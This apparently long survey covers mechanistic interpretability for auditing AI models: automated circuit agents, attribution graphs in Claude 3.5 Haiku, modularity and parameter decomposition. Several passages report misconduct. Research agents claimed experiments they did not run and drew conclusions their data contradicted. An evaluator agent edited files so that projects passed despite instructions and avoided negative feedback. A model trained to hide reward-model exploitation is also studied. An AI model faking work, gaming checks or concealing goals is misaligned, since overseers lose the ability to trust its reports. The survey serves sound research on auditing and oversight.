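On this test, the human groups mostly score higher than the agents' groups, a difference that the comparison of descriptions had partly hidden. But even the human groups score low, so either the heads within each group don't function very similarly or the distance is a crude measure of function. The test also doesn't assess the descriptions, so an agent could group the right heads, explain them wrongly, and still score well.

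### Rerunning the work

Another way to check an agent is to examine its code and run it again. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to do this. It makes three checks:

- **Coherence:** whether the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions fit together.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether the same model in a new session gets the same results without seeing the original report.
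- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for another model or new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task. One successful example is enough.

They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of these, half by repeating published studies and half by investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one item on the reproducibility checklist, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. None of the agents' 20 projects reported adequate measures of uncertainty, and neither did four of the ten human projects.

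Sometimes an agent's conclusion contradicted its own results. An agent repeating the Mary and John study wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, but the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

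Other problems are visible in an agent's code but not in its final report. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they had not. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same work, Chenhao Tan (2025) gives the example of a "validation" step that only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had received.

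MechEvalAgent's verdicts matched those of human judges on more than 80% of checklist items. It identified 67 of the 87 failures that people had found and reported 51 that they had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, agreement fell to about 45%. However, the human judges were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project. The generalizability check is also easy to pass, and none of the agents' projects failed it.

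In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter instructions and restricted file access mostly stopped this, but Bai and colleagues found that the evaluator still tended to avoid giving negative feedback. These problems illustrate Olah's worry about trusting one AI system to audit another. The replication check is particularly vulnerable because a new session of the same model may repeat the original mistake.

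### From running experiments to trusting them

Chenhao Tan argues that by 2025 the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting the results. The costs support this. HyVE's most expensive version cost $1.76 per circuit. At that price, explaining the two million circuits that a 100-billion-parameter model might contain would cost about $3.5 million. Real circuits would cost more to explain, since HyVE's had only two components on average, but money would probably not be the main obstacle.

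Human checking would be much slower. Bai and colleagues' judges needed an average of 2.3 hours for each of the agents' open-ended projects:

2.3 hours × 2 million = 4.6 million hours

That is about 2,300 years of full-time work, so a thousand people would need a little over two years, compared with 38 years to analyse the circuits by hand. If people checked everything, automation would still cut the labour about 17-fold, but cheaper agents would not cut it further. The 2.3-hour review also missed many of the problems MechEvalAgent found.

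Automatic checks could remove this limit if they were reliable. Rerunning the code catches invented experiments and fragile results, but a badly chosen experiment can give the same misleading answer every time. Testing an agent on artificial circuits with known algorithms can reveal that kind of mistake, and the agent is less likely to have memorised the answers than with a famous circuit. That advantage may fade, because Khan and colleagues have released their answers online. Gemini's results on Llama-3-8B also suggest that success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

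A third approach tests whether an explanation predicts something new. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected behaviour from language models and measured how often it still occurred after specific changes to the prompt. In one case, misleading parameter names apparently caused a model to make a coding error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. Another agent then had to predict the effect of each change. The researchers could check these predictions against the measured effects, so they didn't need a human explanation or a judge's opinion of one.

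Some of the predicting agents could use tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, but none of them did better than an agent that only read the transcript. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never whether one caused the other. This shows that an agent can have plenty of accurate information about a model's internals without being any better at predicting what the model will do. The result does not count directly against circuit agents, because they can patch activations as well as read them.

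Newer agents have some of the same difficulties. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026), Yuqiao Tan, He and colleagues asked ten agents to find the best sparse autoencoder feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B. The agents wrote their own test sentences, and the researchers scored the chosen features on sentences the agents had not seen. The best agent scored 92.9 at separating the concept from similar text, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. But when the researchers strengthened the chosen feature to push the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

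That second comparison is harsh, because the agents could measure activations but had no tool to test this intervention before answering. Some of the expert features, by contrast, came from a public collection that people already used for steering. The agents' other main weakness, which is harder to excuse, is that they could design sensible comparisons but often misread the results.

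## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The circuits that AI agents had explained by 2026 mostly came from small research models, and their parts were usually attention heads or whole MLP layers. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that traced circuits made of much smaller parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was selling at the time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku.

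An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to produce one token on one prompt. Building one requires only that prompt, while an edge search such as ACDC requires matching pairs of prompts.

### A stand-in for the MLP layers

Sparse autoencoder features describe what a model represents at one point in the network but not how the model computed it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using many features, few of which are active at once, so it can replace the MLP with parts that people may be able to understand.

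Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. At layer *n*:

aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ)

ŷₙ = D(1, n)a₁ + D(2, n)a₂ + … + D(n, n)aₙ

Here xₙ is the residual stream, aₙ is the list of feature activations, and ŷₙ is the prediction of the MLP's output. Features read through the learned weights E and write through the learned weights D. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises inaccurate predictions and large numbers of active features.

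Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the graphs, because models often repeat a signal in layer after layer. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed the chain into features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, if the repetition does something in the real model, the graph doesn't show it.

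The team trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Haiku. The largest ones compare as follows:

| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The research model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction error.

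### From a replacement model to a graph

Because the replacement model is so often wrong, the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record where every attention head attends, and hold those attention patterns and the model's rescaling steps fixed. At each layer and token, they also add an error node equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original, but the error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

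With attention and rescaling frozen, nothing nonlinear remains between one feature and the next. The effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is then

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the total weight of all the direct routes between them, including routes through attention heads. The target's input is the sum of all the edges that lead to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 5 from features for Texas, 3 from features for capitals, 1 from "Dallas" and −2 from an error node. Its input is 7, and if its threshold is 4, it fires with an activation of 7. Attribution patching also relies on gradients, but only as an approximation. Here the sum is exact, although only for the corrected replacement model.

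At 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has more than 2,000 of them, and the edges can run into the millions. The researchers therefore remove nodes that have little influence on the output. If A is now the table of edge strengths, scaled so that the edges into each node sum to 1, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the choice of threshold had these effects:

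| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that the graph accounts for. The rest comes from error nodes and nodes the researchers removed.

In the last step, a researcher reads text that activates each feature, labels the feature, and groups features that play the same role into a supernode. For example, an acronym prompt containing "Digital" activates three features for that word in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researcher groups the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

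### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features connected with Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Together, these two groups raise the score of "Austin", partly through a group of "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

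Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself by setting each group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals. The model then answered with capitals of other states, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting the features that promote capitals produced answers that were not capitals.

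The researchers also replaced Texas with other places. They took the features for each place from a similar prompt, such as one about Oakland for California, and activated them while inhibiting the Texas features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Replacement for Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
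| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Constantinople, so this is strong evidence that Haiku can use the two-step route. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on that route, because the interventions push features well beyond their usual range. The interventions for the three places that are not US states had to be four times as strong as those for the two that are. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to overcompensate because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

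Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic. One feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph, because both calculations use the same weights and frozen attention. Indirect effects and changes to the model's answer are therefore stronger tests of the graph.

### Plans and hidden goals

Some of the graphs surprised the researchers. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, although Lindsey and colleagues had guessed that it would look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they inhibited the "rabbit" features at the line break, the second line ended in "habit" 95% of the time. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they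 examined.

In a case closer to a safety audit, Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a system that scores a model's answers during training, without disclosing it. They found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they removed the conversation format from the same text. One of the trained model's quirks was adding an unrequested verse to a poem. Inhibiting this feature and related ones cut the chance of that from 48% to 12%.

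Lindsey and colleagues knew which goal they were looking for, and they had trained their transcoder on documents that described the flaws. They warn that in a real audit their method could easily miss the computation that mattered. If the method found nothing wrong, they would treat that as only modest evidence that a model was safe.

### The cost of reading a graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they reached satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When a graph was readable, a trained person could often spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but interventions took more time. In its summary, Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. The team had not extended the method to prompts longer than about 100 tokens.

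Each graph also explains only one token. An answer of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs, and at an hour and a half each, reading them would take

1,000 × 1.5 = 1,500 hours

or about nine months of full-time work. If only a quarter of the graphs gave any insight, three quarters of the answer would still be unexplained. An auditor could choose a few important tokens instead, but Lindsey and colleagues found that long chains of reasoning often have no single token that settles the matter.

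### What a graph leaves out

Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For some prompts, this omits the whole explanation. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an induction head finds what followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. Elhage and colleagues had explained this mechanism in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method could count as a step backwards here.

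Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly chooses B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter beside 1945 but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues had studied the attention heads that find the letter in Chinchilla, but an attribution graph takes the attention patterns of such heads as given.

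Attention could in principle have its own attributions. A head's preference for one position over another depends on the match between a query and a key, and both come from residual streams that are sums of features. If fᵢ are the features at the current position and gⱼ those at the earlier one, the score splits into pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Qfᵢ) · (Kgⱼ)

where Q and K are the head's query and key weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features attracts or repels attention. The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 235 features at each position, there could be about 55,000 for one head and two tokens, and several heads may share the work. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest training a readable replacement for the attention layers, as they did for the MLPs.

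Error nodes hide a different part of the computation. They affect later features, but researchers can neither interpret them nor trace what caused them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data. This is a serious weakness for auditors, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write such text.

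Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names switch off. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and the made-up Michael Batkin, so the analysis again needed a matched pair of prompts.

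Even the parts that a graph does show may work differently in the original model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. In a broader test on the research model, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original and the corrected replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew with each layer. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLPs more accurately but seemed slightly worse on this test, so adding features may not solve the problem.

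### Why a graph is not a map of the model

A graph's attention patterns, error nodes and supernodes are specific to one prompt and can change with a different one. A feature may also play different roles on different prompts. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about the state's laws and government, which are unrelated to the question.

Collecting many graphs would not easily produce a map either, because the same function can involve different features each time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the transcoders grew.

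A map of the whole model would need connections that hold on every prompt. Transcoders provide a simple version, which Ameisen and colleagues call virtual weights:

V(s, t) = (everything *s* writes between the two layers) · (what *t* reads)

This number depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it never changes. But Haiku's 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and since they all share the residual stream, nearly every pair has some connection. Many strong connections are interference between features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. One correction multiplies each weight by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

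corrected weight = V(s, t) × average(aₛaₜ) ÷ average(aₜ)

This correction made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to understand. But if one feature always stops another from firing, the two are never active together, so the correction deletes an important connection. The "can't answer" circuit depends on this kind of inhibition.

Virtual weights also omit connections through attention. A global graph would need to include those connections, predict when each head uses them, and distinguish interference from inhibition. It would also need features that keep the same meaning and level of detail across prompts.

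Ameisen and colleagues came closest to such a graph with two-digit addition, where they could test all 10,000 problems. On 36 + 59, one path in Haiku handles the final digits while another estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers inhibited the features for the 6 in 36, the answer changed from 95 to 98, so only the final digit was wrong. They then restricted the virtual weights to features that were active on at least ten of the problems, and most of the connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for numbers ending in 5. This worked because the task was narrow and they knew every possible input. Even so, they had mislabelled several of these features when they first interpreted them from ordinary text examples.

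### Open tools and larger models

Two months after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method. The *circuit-tracer* library computes graphs for open models and lets users change features to test them, and the website Neuronpedia displays the graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added tools for training cross-layer transcoders and describing their features automatically.

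Training the transcoder is the main upfront use of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. That is an 18-fold increase for a model 4.5 times as large, partly because the larger run would use more features and more text. Researchers can skip this training by using published transcoders, but only for models that already have them.

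### Automatic reading

Later work has focused on reducing the hours people spend grouping features. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) group features using fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and a program records which words activate each feature. Features that always activate on "Texas" go in a Texas group, and features that activate on function words just before "Austin" go in a "say Austin" group.

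On the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B, the automated method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83. A published human version used 21 features in five groups and reached 0.70. Birardi and Paulo then tried to change the model's answer to Austin on questions about 49 other states. They succeeded for 40 states with the automated Texas groups, 38 with the human ones, and none with random features. The automated groups were therefore about as useful as the human ones, despite being much larger.

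They also swapped answers in both directions across four tasks:

| Task | Pairs tested | Redirected with grouped features | Redirected with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The test was lenient, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked at the best strength found by a search. But the random features had the same advantage, so the gap between the columns is good evidence that the groups capture something real. The low score for paintings suggests that the method, which was developed on state capitals, works less well for some kinds of facts.

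*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without transcoders. It groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. Language models then describe each group, and the researchers score each description by how well another model can use it to predict the group's inputs and effects. On the capitals task, the automatic descriptions matched human ones for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and beat them for effects (0.81 against 0.65). However, the system writes several descriptions and keeps the highest-scoring one, which gives it an advantage over people who wrote only one. A person still chooses the number of groups, and the graphs treat attention patterns as given, as Anthropic's do.

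The simplest approach is to ask a language model to sort the features into groups based on their descriptions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did this with GPT-5 mini for about five cents per small graph and 60 cents for a graph of nearly 600 features. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B's graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas. GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of the graphs. It overlooked relevant features in two of the others, and the last graph had no relevant features.

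When Patel and colleagues suppressed the feature groups GPT-5 mini had chosen, the right answer became less likely, and when they amplified the groups, it became more likely. The groups therefore contained features that affected the answer, although GPT-5 mini saw the question and could have guessed that there should be a Texas group. The method worked less well on arithmetic, because the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It also ignores where each feature is active and how the features connect, which a human reader would use.

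At these prices, labelling graphs for all 1,000 tokens of a long answer would cost between $50 and $600, whereas reading them by hand would take nine months. Patel and colleagues tried something similar by labelling graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A second language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers read the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model predicted "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead, as Haiku did with its rhymes. The researchers did not read the other 990 graphs, so they would have missed any harmful mechanism in a graph that the second model rated as uninteresting.

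## Finding modules in trained networks

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt, so an auditor can't use it to decide in advance which parts of a model to ignore. Dividing the model into modules might make that possible. A module is a group of components strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest. If a network divides this way, researchers can study each module alone and set most of them aside for a given question. Olah compared this larger-scale structure to tissue, and the early evidence for it comes from image models.

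### Branches in image models

Some image models have branches, which are parallel sequences of layers that exchange no information until they rejoin. The designers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, split its first two layers into two branches so that they could train it on two chips. They noticed that one branch had learned mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same division between edges and colour appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, use other architectures with two early branches, or train on different photographs.

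Most layers of InceptionV1 have four branches. In mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, the branch that uses five-by-five grids of weights has 96 of the 480 neurons. Voss and colleagues found all 30 of the layer's curve-related neurons in that branch. If training had scattered them at random, each would have had about one chance in five of ending up there:

(96 ÷ 480)³⁰ = 0.2³⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹

In the layer before, mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in one branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. The odds of this happening by chance are less than one in 100 million.

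These calculations rule out a random arrangement, but the five-by-five branches also have the largest grids, which might suit certain features. Voss and colleagues point out that the two layers contain similar features, yet the five-by-five branch specialises in colour in one and in curves in the other. If grid size determined the specialisation, the branch should specialise in the same features in both layers. They suggest instead a feedback loop in which the second half of a branch builds on curve features in the first half, so training favours forming more of them there.

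The specialization is clearest when a branch makes up a small share of its layer. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters, which they could not confidently distinguish from noise. Gorton's autoencoders also found many features spread across the branches of mixed3b. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* used the same kind of tool and found examples of specialization in each of the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e.

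Modules would be more useful if they also formed in networks without branches. To look for them, Voss and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches, and calculated the main patterns of connection between neurons. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with more branches would divide by both, and a small model they trained with four branches in its first layer roughly did. Two branches had mostly black-and-white features and two had colour features, with different levels of detail. Branches therefore probably follow a division that would exist without them, at least among the simple features of the first layers.

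### Cutting a network into clusters

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules using only the weights. They treat a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the neurons into *k* clusters, X₁ to Xₖ, and tries to make the normalized cut as small as possible:

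n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

W is the total strength of the edges leaving a cluster. The cluster's volume, vol, is the sum of the edge strengths at each of its neurons, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice.

Take a network with two inputs (a and b), two hidden neurons (c and d) and two outputs (e and f). Its weights are:

- a to c: 4
- a to d: 1
- b to d: −4
- c to e: 5
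- c to f: −1
- d to f: 5

The edge strengths at the six neurons add up to 5, 4, 10, 10, 5 and 6. If one cluster is {a, c, e} and the other is {b, d, f}, each has a volume of 20, and only the two edges of strength 1 cross between them:

n-cut = 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2

A poor division, such as {a, d, e} and {b, c, f}, cuts the four strong edges instead:

n-cut = 18/20 + 18/20 = 1.8

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the probability that an edge leaves its cluster, if we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of its edges with a chance proportional to the edge's strength. This probability is 10% for the good division and 90% for the poor one.

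Any network with uneven weights will divide into clusters to some extent, so a low n-cut alone is weak evidence of modules. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled networks too, and compared the results, using 12 clusters. The table gives some of their n-cuts and, in brackets, the share of edge strength that leaves a cluster. The ImageNet rows are for single networks, and the others are averages over five.

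| Network and training | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 (84%) | 10.17 (85%) |
| The same with dropout and pruning | 8.35 (70%) | 9.25 (77%) |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruning | 10.46 (87%) | 10.03 (84%) |
| VGG, small colour photographs | 8.19 (68%) | 3.82 (32%) |
| The same with dropout and pruning | 6.34 (53%) | 7.98 (66%) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 7.80 (65%) | 8.21 (68%) |
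| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 4.13 (34%) | 4.19 (35%) |

All six of the ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues tested divided into clusters better than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions, so training does arrange the weights of these networks into clusters. But the clusters are weak. In the fully connected network trained with dropout and pruning, 70% of the edge strength still leaves its cluster, so nobody could study one of those clusters in isolation. The figure for ResNet-50 is 34%, but it is almost as low for the shuffled versions, so little of that comes from how training arranged the weights. Some other networks divide worse than their shuffled versions. The best results mostly came from networks after pruning, which removed 90% of the weights and is not a standard part of training.

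### Whether the clusters do different jobs

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form because parts of the network work on different things. To test this, they placed two digits side by side in each image. In one version, both digits were the same and the label was that digit. In the other, the digits were random and the label was their sum modulo 10, so it would help to process each half separately. After pruning, the networks trained to add the digits clustered better than their shuffled versions by 0.72, compared with 0.11 for the networks trained on matching digits. When pictures of clothing replaced the digits, the margins were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35.

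Another experiment, which mixed digits with images of vertical lines for the network to count, went against the idea. If different regions had handled the two kinds of image, the n-cut should have been lower than for either kind alone. It was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. However, the line images were so artificial that the result may not generalize.

Filan and colleagues also trained networks to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random pixels. Without dropout, these networks were about as clusterable as those trained on real digits (8.75 against 9.15 when shuffled). Random images have no subtasks for a module to perform, so this result is a good reason to doubt that a cluster in the weights must have a recognisable function.

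Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters more directly. They measured each cluster's importance (how much the network's performance depends on it) and coherence (how consistently its neurons respond to the same features of the input). They found groups of neurons with both properties, which shows that some structural clusters are also functional, but a coherence score does not identify what a cluster does. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, similarly criticized the methods of the time, which they said "fail to link modules to their functionality".

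Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers. Transformers are probably harder to divide into modules because the shared residual stream connects nearly every pair of components. They can still contain functional groups, and the 28 neurons that do much of Llama-3.1-8B's addition are a good candidate for a module. However, researchers found those neurons by studying arithmetic, not by clustering the weights.

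### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

Clustering puts each neuron in exactly one group. If a network uses superposition, the same neurons and weights may serve several functions, and no grouping of neurons will separate those functions. Splitting each weight into a sum of parts might. For example, if a weight of 5 consists of 3 for one function and 2 for another, researchers could write it as 3 + 2 and study each part separately.

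Parameter decomposition does this for all the weights at once. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It writes the network's full list of parameters, θ, as a sum of parameter components, each as long as θ itself:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Training adjusts the components to reduce three penalties:

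- **Faithfulness:** the difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. This is a stricter requirement than reproducing the model's behaviour, because different weights can behave identically.
- **Minimality:** the change in the output when the network runs on only the *k* components that seem to matter most for that input.
- **Simplicity:** the number of layers, and of directions within each layer, that the active components use.

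Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks with known correct answers. One network compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Standard ways of factoring its weight matrix can find at most two parts. APD found all five, with almost exactly the right directions (a cosine similarity of 0.998), but their magnitudes were about 11% too small.

The second network is a better test of the objection from superposition. It has 50 neurons and learns to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, so the functions have to share neurons. APD still found a component for each function. Removing half of the components, apart from those for the active inputs, usually changed the output only slightly. Some components also contained part of a second function, more often when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers. Functions can therefore share neurons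 and weights and still be separable, at least when the network is tiny and the researchers know what to look for.

APD could not scale. Splitting a model of 67 million parameters into 10,000 components would mean training 670 billion numbers. Users also had to guess *k* in advance, and the results were sensitive to the guess. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoided both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

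W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, a piece takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A second network predicts how important each piece is on each input, as a number *g* from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies every piece by

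m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises high values of g, so a piece counts as important only if the network needs it. SPD found the right answer in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

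Random multipliers rarely produce the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced VPD, a method that adds an adversary to search for the multipliers that change the output most. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so VPD counts both as important.

In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD split 24 matrices that contain 28 million of them. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, were important at any one token. A language model rated the pieces about as coherent as transcoder features. Offering VPD eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number it used, whereas transcoders given more features kept splitting them into narrower ones.

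The pieces often span several components of the model's architecture. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention. Researchers who treat each head as a unit, as in the Mary and John circuit, could easily miss a function that several heads share.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand. It was active on emoticons, and after they rewrote its output direction, the model tended to complete emoticons with a surprised face. But they chose this edit because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit.

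The decomposition performs considerably worse than the original model. With only the important pieces in place, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. An adversary given 20 steps changed the output moderately, but one given 320 steps severely degraded it, so some supposedly unimportant pieces still matter in combination.

The adversary also made circuits much larger. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. Keeping only six pieces raises this to 0.90. These pieces have a simple interpretation, in which one path carries the information that a princess is female and another recognises that a pronoun may follow "lost". But when the adversary could partly restore the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the adversary switched on, VPD found a circuit of 150 pieces, and the adversary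 still cut the probability to 0.44.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same fault, because the usual search methods don't use an adversary. Their test may be too strict, since an adversary can exploit tiny effects that would never combine in normal use, and they have not settled how much robustness to require. So 150 pieces may be more than an auditor needs to understand, but the six-piece explanation leaves out how the model suppresses other answers.

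The important pieces change from token to token, so an auditor who finds that 2.1% of them matter for one prediction cannot set aside the other 98% when studying the next. On "The prince lost", the circuit for "his" has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear in the princess circuit. Understanding both predictions therefore takes 215 pieces, and an auditor asking about manipulation would need to cover far more than two predictions.

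Larger groups of pieces would help, but grouping is VPD's least developed step. VPD has split this model into pieces but has not yet divided it into modules. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping step carefully and seldom used it. It groups pieces that are important at the same token, so it would miss an induction circuit, whose parts can act at different tokens.

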